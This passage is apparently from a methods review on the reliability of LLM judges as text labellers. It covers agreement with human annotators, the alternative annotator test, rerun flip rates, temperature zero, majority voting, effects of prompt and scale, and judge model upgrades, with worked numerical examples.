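On average, both judges agreed with the first expert more closely than the second expert did. This doesn't show that the judges are better than people at the task, because the second expert may have read the codebook in an unusual way, and the study did not report how well the judges agreed with that expert. Agreement between the two experts was also measured on fewer texts. The sample covered all 14 models but had only about 23 replies from each, too few to show whether the judges made more mistakes on some models than on others.

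For the claim, the main judge's kappa of 0.52 is almost the same as the experts' 0.54. Alnasser and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the categories. Merging "maintained" with "modified", and "abandoned" with "replaced", raises both figures to 0.67, which supports their conclusion.

But another of their results suggests that the judge also has a problem of its own with claim labels, even though the judge and the experts had similar kappas. The experts gave the same claim label to 69 of the 100 replies, and the judge matched it on only 31 of those (44.9%). For the other attributes, it matched the experts' shared label in 84% to 96% of cases.

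This result is hard to reconcile with the judge's 70.9% agreement with the first expert across all 320 replies. Even if the judge agreed with that expert on all 31 replies where the two people disagreed, it matched the expert on at most 62 of these 100, and therefore on at least 75% of the other 220. Either the 100 were unusually hard for the judge, or one of the published figures is wrong. Alnasser and colleagues report that models maintained their claim in 65.0% of replies and modified it in 18.4%. The combined figure of 83.4% is more reliable than the division between maintained and modified claims.

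### Averages that hide weak labels

*Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked a judge that looks for undesirable social behaviour in chatbots, such as flattering users or claiming to have a body. Three pairs of people each labelled 30 replies for whether they showed a particular behaviour. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.71 with the annotators, compared with 0.76 between the annotators themselves. The annotators' kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 across pairs, so the 0.05 gap is little evidence that the judge agrees with people less than they agree with each other.

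Yes-or-no labels make it possible to calculate how often the judge matched the two people when they agreed with each other. They agreed on 80 of the 90 replies. On each of the other ten, the judge had to match exactly one of them. The judge matched 156 of the 180 human labels, so 146 of those matches were on replies where the people agreed. Each such reply counts as two matches, so the judge gave the shared label on 73 of the 80 replies, or 91%.

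A second check had 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine behaviours. Overall, the judge's kappa with people was 0.65, and the people's was 0.73. Individual behaviours varied much more:

| Behaviour | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and people |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal experiences | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Expressing emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Imitating human speech | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Using hooks to prolong the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 |
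| Deferring to the user | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Flattering the user | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Each figure is rough because there are only 20 replies per behaviour, but the result for flattery is concerning. The two people agreed on 18 of the 20 replies, and by the same arithmetic the judge matched them on 13 of those 18. Huang and colleagues report flattery in 54% of checks across 26 models, which makes it one of the three most common failures, so one of their main findings depends on one of the judge's weakest labels.

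The researchers also revised the codebook until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of each behaviour. With the same wording, GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of only 0.44 in the second check, and 0.18 for conversation hooks, so the wording may suit Claude better than other models. A good result in a human check therefore applies to the model and prompt tested, and a study that changes either needs a new check.

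Reese and colleagues found an even wider range of agreement. Three judges answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 chatbot replies. Overall kappa with the human labels was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. Kappa on single questions ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini. Some of that range comes from differences between judges, but it was still wide when the three judges' answers were combined by majority vote. The vote had an overall kappa of 0.74, with 0.97 for whether the reply failed to suggest professional help and 0.34 for whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion.

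Deciding whether a reply embellishes a delusion takes more judgment than deciding whether it suggests seeing a professional, because embellishment is a matter of degree. If a study reported only the 0.74, readers would have no reason to doubt its count of replies that embellish delusions.

### Which human label is the standard

When annotators disagree, researchers have to decide which label the judge should match, and the choice can change the result dramatically. Suppose three people give yes-or-no labels to 100 texts. They all agree on 50 and split two to one on the rest. The judge matches the shared label on 40 of the clear texts and, in effect, flips a coin on the others:

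| Standard | Clear texts matched | Split texts matched | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one annotator | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 90% |
| The majority | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 65% |

When there are only two possible labels and the annotators disagree, either answer from the judge matches at least one person. The first standard therefore gives the judge credit for guessing on the texts that people find difficult. A guess is less likely to match when the list of topics is long, but the first standard is still the easier one to meet.

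Reese and colleagues used a third standard, in which the raters discussed each disagreement and settled on one answer. This can correct slips that a vote would miss. It also makes their kappa of 0.80 between raters too low a benchmark for the judges. The 0.80 measures how well the raters matched each other, but the judges were compared with the final answers, which a typical rater would match more often. Suppose the raters had agreed on 90% of the answers before the discussion, then settled each remaining case in favour of one rater. On average, a rater would match 95% of the final answers. A judge that reached a kappa of 0.80 with the final answers would therefore still agree with them less than a typical rater did.

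### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can replace a human annotator. It needs at least two people, and preferably three or more, who have labelled the same texts. For category labels, it works like this:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
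2. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. In a tie, both get a point.
3. Divide each total by the number of texts. The results are called advantage probabilities.
4. Test whether the judge's probability is higher than the person's minus a cost allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
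5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The fourth step uses a t-test, with t = (d − ε) ÷ (s ÷ √n). Here d is the person's advantage probability minus the judge's, s is the standard deviation of the difference across texts, and n is the number of texts. Suppose that on 100 texts the judge and the person tie 75 times, the person does better 15 times and the judge does better ten times. The advantage probabilities are 0.90 for the person and 0.85 for the judge, so d is 0.05, and s is 0.5. Calderon and colleagues suggest three allowances, depending on the annotator:

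| Annotator | ε | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.20 | −3.0 | 0.002 |
| Trained worker | 0.15 | −2.0 | 0.024 |
| Crowd worker | 0.10 | −1.0 | 0.16 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good for the judge if it were really behind by the full allowance. With the same labels, the judge beats an expert but not a crowd worker. For the trained worker, the result depends on the other annotators, because the correction for multiple tests uses all the p-values.

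The allowance, ε, is the test's main weakness. It rests on the argument that expert labels cost more, so a researcher should accept a larger loss to avoid paying for them. But that argument is about money, and readers of a study mostly want to know whether the labels are right. The choice of ε also largely determines the result. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of values with four models on their ten datasets, and nearly every model passed with ε above 0.3 and failed with ε below 0.05. A study that uses the test should report the advantage probabilities as well as whether the model passed, so that readers can apply their own allowance.

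In the main experiments, which used GPT-4o and other models of its generation, the test separated easy labels from difficult ones. Five of the six models passed on yes-or-no questions about how articles presented climate change. When the models rated replies to queer teenagers on ten aspects of emotional support, they all passed for sensitivity and all failed on four other aspects.

An unreliable judge can pass the test when some labels are rare. Annotators gave one set of summaries the top score for consistency in 89% of cases, so a judge that always gave the top score would tie with them often enough to pass. Similarly, a judge that never used the label "religion" could pass a yes-or-no test on a sample with few religious texts. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts whose majority label is rare. They also ask researchers to report agreement among the human annotators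 alongside the result, because a judge can easily do as well as people who label carelessly.

They recommend 50 to 100 texts, though a strict allowance can require 150. Each person also has to label at least 30 of them for the t-test to work, which rules out many crowdsourced datasets, where each worker labels only a few texts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Calderon co-wrote, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of texts with three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement can rise from 0.40 to just under 0.44, so alpha can fall to just above 0.56.

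That limit is looser than it sounds. Two of the three labels are still human, so replacing the third leaves one of the three pairs of labels unchanged. The average falls from 0.60 to 0.56 when agreement between the judge and a person is roughly 0.54.

Omar and colleagues tested the procedure in simulations where they knew the correct labels. With 200 texts, it accepted 98% of the simulated judges that were more accurate than the annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. They then tried 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. With the standard prompt, every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and even the best model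 lowered it to 0.61. A current judge's success on one attribute is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed on another.

Passing is also weaker evidence when people barely agree, because the allowance grows with human disagreement. A judge that labelled at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which is still far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. At 0.2, a judge that passes can replace one more annotator, but neither one's labels are reliable enough to support a finding. In another simulation, where the annotators belonged to two groups with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. Passing therefore doesn't show that a judge reflects the smaller group's views. If enough people from each group label every text, researchers can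 run the test separately for each group.

### Texts with more than one reasonable label

These comparisons usually start from one label per person per text. Guerdan and colleagues object that this can make the wrong judge look best. When two labels are reasonable, people and judges may recognise the same ambiguity but choose different labels, and the agreement score counts the difference as an error.

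Suppose human annotators judge whether 100 replies are flattering. Forty clearly are, 30 clearly are not, and either answer is reasonable for the other 30. When they have to choose, the annotators answer no for these borderline replies. Judge A gets all 70 clear replies right but answers yes for the borderline ones. Judge B answers no for the borderline replies, as the annotators do, but gets 15 of the clear ones wrong.

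| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's single labels | 70% | 85% |
| Share of labels that are reasonable | 100% | 85% |

A researcher who had only the single labels would choose judge B, which makes all the real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues found a similar reversal with real judges when they compared five commercial models that rated texts for toxicity. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that accounts for ambiguity. This result covers only toxicity, which is unusually open to interpretation, so the difference may be smaller for topics.

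Their remedy is to have annotators mark every label they consider reasonable. For the Python script that solves a mathematical problem, an annotator could mark both "programming" and "mathematics". For yes-or-no questions, a "maybe" option serves the same purpose if the instructions tell annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The judge can answer in the same format, which shows whether it detects the ambiguity or arbitrarily picks one of the reasonable answers.

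Even with the extra labels, researchers have to decide how to count borderline texts. In the example, judge A labels 70% of the replies as flattering, and each of its labels is reasonable, but people's single labels give a share of 40%. Guerdan and colleagues would count a text as flattering if the share of people who consider that label reasonable passes a cut-off, and they treat the choice of cut-off as a policy decision. Researchers could also report that 40% of the replies are flattering on every reasonable reading and 70% on at least one. If two generators differ by less than this 30-point gap, the difference may depend on how the judge treats borderline replies.

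## How labels change with reruns, prompts and judge models

A judge may label the same text differently when it is rerun, or when the prompt, rating scale or model changes. Researchers need to measure these effects separately because they have different remedies.

The flip rate is a useful measure of how much labels change between reruns. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) calculates it for each text as the share of run pairs with different labels, then averages over the texts. Suppose a judge labels one text "religion" in seven runs and "philosophy" in three. The ten runs make 45 pairs, and the labels differ in 7 × 3 = 21 of them, so the flip rate for that text is 47%.

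Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure the effect of changing the prompt or model with the switch rate, which is the share of items whose label changes when one feature of the judge changes. For graded labels, researchers can also report the shift in the mean score. Opposite changes to individual texts cancel out in the total, so it is best to report the individual changes as well.

The switch rate also includes labels that a plain rerun would have changed. If a judge changes 5% of its labels on a rerun and 6% with a reworded prompt, the rewording probably had little effect.

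### Running the same judge again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the judges labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original article. In another, they compared two chatbots' answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. This is Krippendorff's alpha between each judge's own three runs:

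| Judge | Summaries | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-32B, the most stable of the three judges, gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the chat comparisons. Stronger models have since appeared, so these figures are weak evidence of how stable current judges are.

Stability also depends on the attribute. Smith, Ho and Laux (2026), in *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, had five models from 2024 and 2025 each label lyrics three times on four yes-or-no attributes. They measured agreement between each model's own runs with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. It was 0.72 to 0.83 for whether the narrator has high self-esteem, but 0.47 to 0.68 for whether the narrator seeks recognition. *Towards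 Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) also calculates Fleiss' kappa separately for each label, over five runs.

Two judges can have the same flip rate even if one changes its labels occasionally on many texts and the other changes them often on a few. Ayyagari therefore splits the rate into the share of texts whose label ever changes between runs and the flip rate among those texts. In a pilot study, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 questions, ten times each. Its verdict changed at least once on 20% of the questions, and 32.2% of the pairs of runs on those questions disagreed, which gives an overall flip rate of 6.4%. The share of texts with any change rises with the number of runs, so it can be compared only between judges run the same number of times.

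Labels that change between runs often have little effect on totals. Suppose a judge chooses between "religion" and "philosophy" at random, with equal probability, for 1,000 of 10,000 texts. The number of texts labelled religion would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 16, or 0.16% of the full set. When Ayyagari used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rank ten models, about 5% of its verdicts flipped between runs, but the sets of top-ranked models never changed. Reruns matter more when a study relies on the labels of particular texts, or when a label is so rare that a few texts make up much of its total.

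### What temperature zero hides

Many researchers try to prevent these changes by setting the judge's temperature to zero. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. At temperature 1, it picks a token at random according to those probabilities, and at temperature zero it picks the most likely one.

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.55 to "religion" and 0.45 to "philosophy" for each of 100 borderline texts. At temperature 1, two runs agree on about half of the texts. At temperature 0, the judge labels all 100 "religion" on every run. But the two probabilities are still close, so a small change to the prompt could change many of the labels to "philosophy".

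Temperature zero can also bias a count. Suppose the judge gives each of 100 texts a 45% probability of being about philosophy and a 55% probability of being about another topic. If those probabilities are accurate, about 45 of the texts are about philosophy. Sampling at temperature 1 would label about 45 texts "philosophy", though often the wrong ones, while temperature zero would label none. Temperature zero still gets slightly more individual labels right, about 55 compared with about 50. *GYROval* (2026) cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may reduce random variation only by adding bias.

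Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the judges' labels for the summaries with human labels in three ways. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries:

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
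| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that turning sampling off makes a judge less accurate, but the evidence is weak because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviation between runs. With sampling off, the judges did become perfectly repeatable without becoming more accurate.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a similar result for a descriptive label. A judge scored 30 responses for sycophancy five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. The correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended level of sycophancy was about 0.88 at every temperature. Averaging five scores removes much of the noise, so scores from a single run at temperature 1 would probably correlate less well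 with the intended level.

Temperature zero does not guarantee identical labels either. *Instability Floors* (2026) explains that temperature controls only how the model picks a token, not how it calculates the scores behind the probabilities. Those scores can vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the server processes in the same batch. When two labels are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ. *GYROval* describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. With software that made the calculation independent of the batch, all 1,000 outputs were the same.

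The remaining instability varies widely between judges:

- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that going from temperature 1 to zero cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%.
- Ayyagari ran four judges ten times at temperature zero on 5,000 comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13% of pairs of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 5%.
- *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had newer models grade 15 exam answers three times. Alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

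Researchers who want to use temperature zero can first label a sample several times at a higher temperature to find the borderline texts, which are the ones whose labels change. A single run at temperature zero would not distinguish these texts from the rest.

### Voting over repeated runs

Another common remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority label. This works well if the errors on different runs are independent. For example, if each run is right 80% of the time, the majority of three runs is then right 89.6% of the time. In practice, a judge tends to make the same mistakes on every run.

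*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate between runs. It ran individual models repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. A correlation of 0 means that an error on one run makes an error on the next no more likely, and 1 means that the judge is wrong on exactly the same pairs each time. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models.

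Their formula for predicting a majority's accuracy gives each text its own probability q that the judge labels it correctly on a given run. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose average is the judge's overall accuracy and whose spread depends on the error correlation. When the correlation is high, most values of q are close to 0 or 1. The judge then almost always gets a text right or almost always gets it wrong, and voting can change the result only for the few texts in between. For a judge with 80% accuracy, the formula gives these results:

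| Error correlation | One run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.70 | 80.0% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The formula fits what Yang and colleagues observed. On LLMBar, its predictions were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independent errors. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

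Majority voting raised accuracy by more than this in Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, perhaps because their judges changed their answers more often. But Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose only from 79.4% to 80.6%, whereas it would have risen to about 89% if its errors had been independent across runs. A few repeated runs can reveal unstable labels, but they cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time. Using different models might help if their errors are less alike.

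### Changing the prompt or the scale

Rewording a prompt can change the labels even when the meaning stays the same. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tested such prompts on social science labelling tasks and found substantial differences in the labels, especially when the task required interpretation. It recommends reporting how often pairs of prompts give the same label, instead of looking for one ideal prompt.

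Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared the effects of the prompt, the scale and the model. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated sentences that another model, Grok 4.1, had written. They rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Each judge used every combination of four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three prompts, which made 120 designs for each attribute. The base prompt only stated the task and the scale, the short one added instructions and three examples, and the long one defined the points on the scale and added more examples.

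Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every score to the 1 to 7 scale and compared it with the average rating from 10 people for sentiment or 15 for toxicity. On average, a design's mean score differed from the human mean by 0.11 points (0.07 for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity). Only 7% of the designs were off by more than 0.3 points. The researchers conclude that judges are broadly trustworthy in aggregate, and their results support this well for the average sentiment or toxicity of a large set of sentences.

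A judge's scores for individual sentences were less precise, differing from the human average by 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. Some of this difference comes from rounding, because a human average can fall between two whole numbers. A judge that always chose the nearest whole number would still be off by about 0.25 points on average.

The next table gives the average and largest shifts in a judge's mean score when only one feature of the design changed:

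| Feature changed | Sentiment: average | Sentiment: largest | Toxicity: average | Toxicity: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The largest shift, 0.93 points, is more than 15% of the full range, and it came from changing only the scale. The −3 to 3 scale caused most of the shift in toxicity ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges treated 0 as "neutral", although a harmless sentence should get −3 on this scale. After conversion, a 0 becomes a 4, which the human instructions define as moderately toxic. Making this mistake on 31% of the sentences would be enough to raise a judge's average by 0.93. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the largest shift from changing the scale was 0.29 and the average shift was 0.07.

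Longer prompts reduced the problem by explaining what the numbers meant. For toxicity, the average deviation from the human ratings fell from 0.21 with the base prompt to 0.12 with the long one. For sentiment, where 0 is the neutral point, prompt length made almost no difference. The sensible remedy is to choose a scale whose numbers fit the attribute, or at least to define the numbers in the prompt.

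Human raters also agreed less about toxicity (alpha = 0.68) than about sentiment (alpha = 0.86). Persona labels such as "manipulative" are probably more like toxicity in this respect, so the design of the judge is likely to matter more for them than it did for sentiment.

### Two accurate judges with different totals

In the second part of the study, the same ten models judged whether 600 answers to exam questions were correct, with the right answer provided. Vaugrante and Hagendorff again tested three prompts, along with two levels of reasoning effort (the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers), which made 60 designs in total. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but this figure overstates how accurate the judges were, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as the truth when at least 90% of the designs gave it. All 60 designs agreed on 429 answers, so none could be marked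 wrong on those.

Leniency is the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. It fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long one. That is a drop of 28.9 percentage points, but it is a share of a small number of errors. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts, so the published rates give these approximate counts:

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Net effect on the share marked correct |
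|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 330 | 76 | +2.1 points |
| Long | 249 | 226 | +0.2 points |

The long prompt changed 3.1% of the labels, with 2.5% going from correct to incorrect and 0.6% from incorrect to correct. It therefore lowered the share of answers marked correct by about 1.9 points, although accuracy barely changed.

Switching models had a larger effect. Gemini 3.7 Flash was 94.1% accurate and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.6%, but Gemini's leniency was 97.2% and GPT-5.6 Terra's was 41.1%. By the same calculation, Gemini overstated the share of correct answers by 5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Terra understated it by 0.8 points. Two studies using these judges would report shares 6.4 points apart for the same answers. Topic totals can differ in the same way if one judge applies "religion" more broadly than another.

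Reducing the judge's reasoning effort made no measurable difference to its accuracy or leniency. Labels changed in 2.0% of cases between the two effort levels, but rerunning the judge at the same effort might have produced some or all of those changes.

### How much depends on the model

Vaugrante and Hagendorff describe the choice of model as the main source of variance. This is clearest for the exam answers, where changing the model altered 4.1% of the verdicts on average and changing the prompt altered 2.5%. On the 47 answers where fewer than 90% of the designs agreed, changing the model altered 36.5%.

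The ratings support the claim less consistently. The model had the largest average effect on mean sentiment scores, but the scale had a larger effect on mean toxicity scores unless the researchers excluded the −3 to 3 scale. The prompt and the scale also affected the size of the errors on individual toxicity ratings more than the model did. But the model had the most influence on whether a judge rated sentences too high or too low. Changing the model reversed the direction of the error in 83% of comparisons, compared with 38% to 53% for changing the scale or the prompt.

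Other studies also found that different models disagree more than reruns of one model do. In the study by Smith and colleagues, kappa between the five models was about 0.61 for self-esteem and 0.42 for seeking recognition, lower than between any single model's own runs. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each. Differences between the judges accounted for about 32% of the variation in scores, and differences between reruns of the same judge for 7.8%. Most of the rest came from the essays themselves. These were quality grades, which may vary more than topic labels do.

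All twelve judges' scores had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. A researcher who chose a judge by its correlation would have missed these differences.

### When a judge is upgraded

A newer or larger judge does not always give better labels. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of quality judgments with known answers. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, and also improved it on a set of everyday chat comparisons. After a correction for multiple testing, these were the only two significant changes among 18 comparisons of neighbouring models. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points.

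The effect also depended on the task. The largest Qwen3 model did much better than the smallest on LLMBar but scored slightly lower on two of the other sets, where the differences were within the margin of error. These results cover only two families of models, so they don't show that upgrades rarely help. A researcher who upgrades a judge still has to test the new one on the attribute being labelled.

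Upgrading a judge model can change its scores even if its accuracy stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of the same models score research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.73 standard deviations on the larger of two sets. Because the shifts went in opposite directions, researchers can't correct for an upgrade in advance by assuming that the newer judge is stricter.

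Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific reasons for each one and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the model scored computer code normally. Judged by its average score alone, the model would have seemed just more lenient.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change:

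| What the new version does | What to do |
|---|---|
| Moves all scores up or down but keeps their order | Adjust the scores |
| Puts the texts in a different order | Rescore the old texts |
| Gives most texts the same score | Do not use the new version |

On the two pairs of open models tested, a linear adjustment to the scores could correct less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. Category labels are even harder to adjust, because correcting a label's total does not show which texts should be labelled differently.

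### Studies that outlast their judge

A study that runs for months may have to change judges because a provider withdraws a model. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 this way between the Portuguese and English parts of the study. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform retired the older one before the comparison. Some model names are aliases that always point to the latest version, so a judge may also change while its name stays the same.

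A change of judge model can look like a change in the texts. In Sunkavalli's study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points. A school that made this switch between two years would have seen its scores fall steeply, even if its students wrote just as well.

A dated model name, where one exists, keeps the judge's version fixed. If the judge has to change, relabelling the old texts shows how much of a difference in the results comes from the new judge. Suppose a judge finds religion in 3% of one generator's texts, and a year later a new judge finds it in 5% of a newer generator's texts. If the new judge also finds religion in 5% of the old texts, then by its standard both generators write about religion equally often, and the whole rise came from the change of judge. When relabelling all the old texts is too expensive, relabelling a random sample gives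 an estimate of the new judge's rate on them. If the old judge is still available, it can also label some of the new texts.

Researchers can catch silent updates by relabelling a small set of texts at regular intervals. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100. For a rare label such as "religion", the set has to include many texts near the boundary. The rerun flip rate also matters, because a judge that changes 5% of its labels on every run will change some labels in the set even without an update.

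Researchers should also store the judge's raw output for every text, with the prompt, settings, date and exact model version. If the program that extracts the labels has a fault, they can then fix it and extract the labels again without rerunning the judge. When Smith and colleagues checked their files in August 2026, 53,538 of the 69,130 responses from GPT-4o-mini's third run were missing. The same version was still available, so they used it to label the affected lyrics again, and they call the result a replication, not a recovery of the original labels. They could not recover the complete third run for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

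### Replies that the program cannot read

In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the program that extracts the judge's verdict could not find one in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies. Many of these replies reached the length limit before the verdict appeared. Ayyagari thinks the model was repeating itself, partly because the study had set its reasoning to the minimum. Requiring the judge to fill in a fixed set of fields almost eliminated the failures.

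A failure does more damage when the program replaces it with a default value. If 5% of a judge's replies are unreadable and the program records them all as "mathematics", the share of mathematics rises by up to five percentage points, and the final table of labels doesn't show the mistake. The default can also be an old label. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated a silent update by giving a judge a stricter prompt. When a content filter blocked three of the 1,498 texts in one set, the program kept their earlier scores. Three texts were too few to have much effect, but many such failures would have made the judge seem more stable than it was.

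Yang and colleagues found this problem in their own work. In one experiment, two judges debated which of two answers was better, and the final verdicts were often much more accurate than the first ones. For the smallest Qwen3 model paired with GLM-5.1, a strong judge, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points. But whenever the program could not read a first verdict, it recorded "A", meaning the first answer. If the first answer was the better one about half the time, these defaults were right about half the time, so accuracy would have risen once the program could read a later reply, even if the debate had changed nothing. Yang and colleagues had not saved the raw replies or a record of the failures, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

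## When a second judge counts as independent evidence

Running a judge again cannot expose a mistake that it makes every time. A different judge might, so researchers often have another model relabel the same texts and see whether the finding holds. The argument for this *cross-judge replication* has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A single-judge artefact comes from the habits of one judge.
2. A different judge does not have those habits.
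3. Therefore, a finding that both judges produce comes from the texts.

The weak point is the second premise, because two judges can have the same habit. Suppose a researcher thinks a finding is as likely to be an artefact as to be real. If it is real, a second judge would find it 90% of the time. If it is an artefact, the second judge would find it only if it shared the first judge's habit. The probability that the finding is real then depends on how likely the judges are to share the habit:

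| Chance that the judges share the habit | Probability real if it replicates | Probability real if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |

If the judges probably share the habit, a successful replication adds little to the original 50%, but a failed replication is still strong evidence against the finding, as long as the second judge labelled enough texts.

The conclusion is also weaker than it seems, because two judges can both detect a real difference between texts and mislabel it. In the earlier example of the numbered lists, the two generators differed in layout. If both judges mistook numbered lists for teaching, they would report that difference in layout as a difference in teaching.

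### What can replicate

A second judge can reproduce the individual labels, the share of texts with each label, the order of the generators or just the direction of a difference. In this invented example, two judges look for the persona of a teacher:

| Generator | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 18% |
| B | 20% | 13% |
| C | 10% | 11% |

The judges agree on the order, so the finding that A sounds like a teacher more often than C replicates. The second judge's ratio is only 1.6, though, so the claim that A does so three times as often doesn't replicate. The table doesn't show whether the judges gave that label to the same texts.

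A second judge is more likely to reproduce a weaker claim, but the match is also more likely to be luck. Two judges that labelled at random would agree on which of two generators was higher half the time, and on the order of three generators one time in six. Real judges can disagree even on direction, as two of Liu and colleagues' judges did about which questions led to more advice to visit a clinic. But an overall pattern can replicate even when the individual labels are poor. Alnasser and colleagues report that a second judge reproduced their aggregate results, although their main judge had a kappa of only 0.52 with the expert on what happened to the original claim.

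Won and Hu (2026) ran a more detailed replication in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*. They compared two ways of getting a model to give advice about personal relationships as, say, a Korean speaker would. Either the model answered in Korean and the answer was translated into English, or it answered in English after being told to respond as a native Korean speaker. GPT-4o scored the answers for five features of style and eight kinds of practical guidance. It rated the persona answers as less formal, less concrete and less attuned to other people's feelings.

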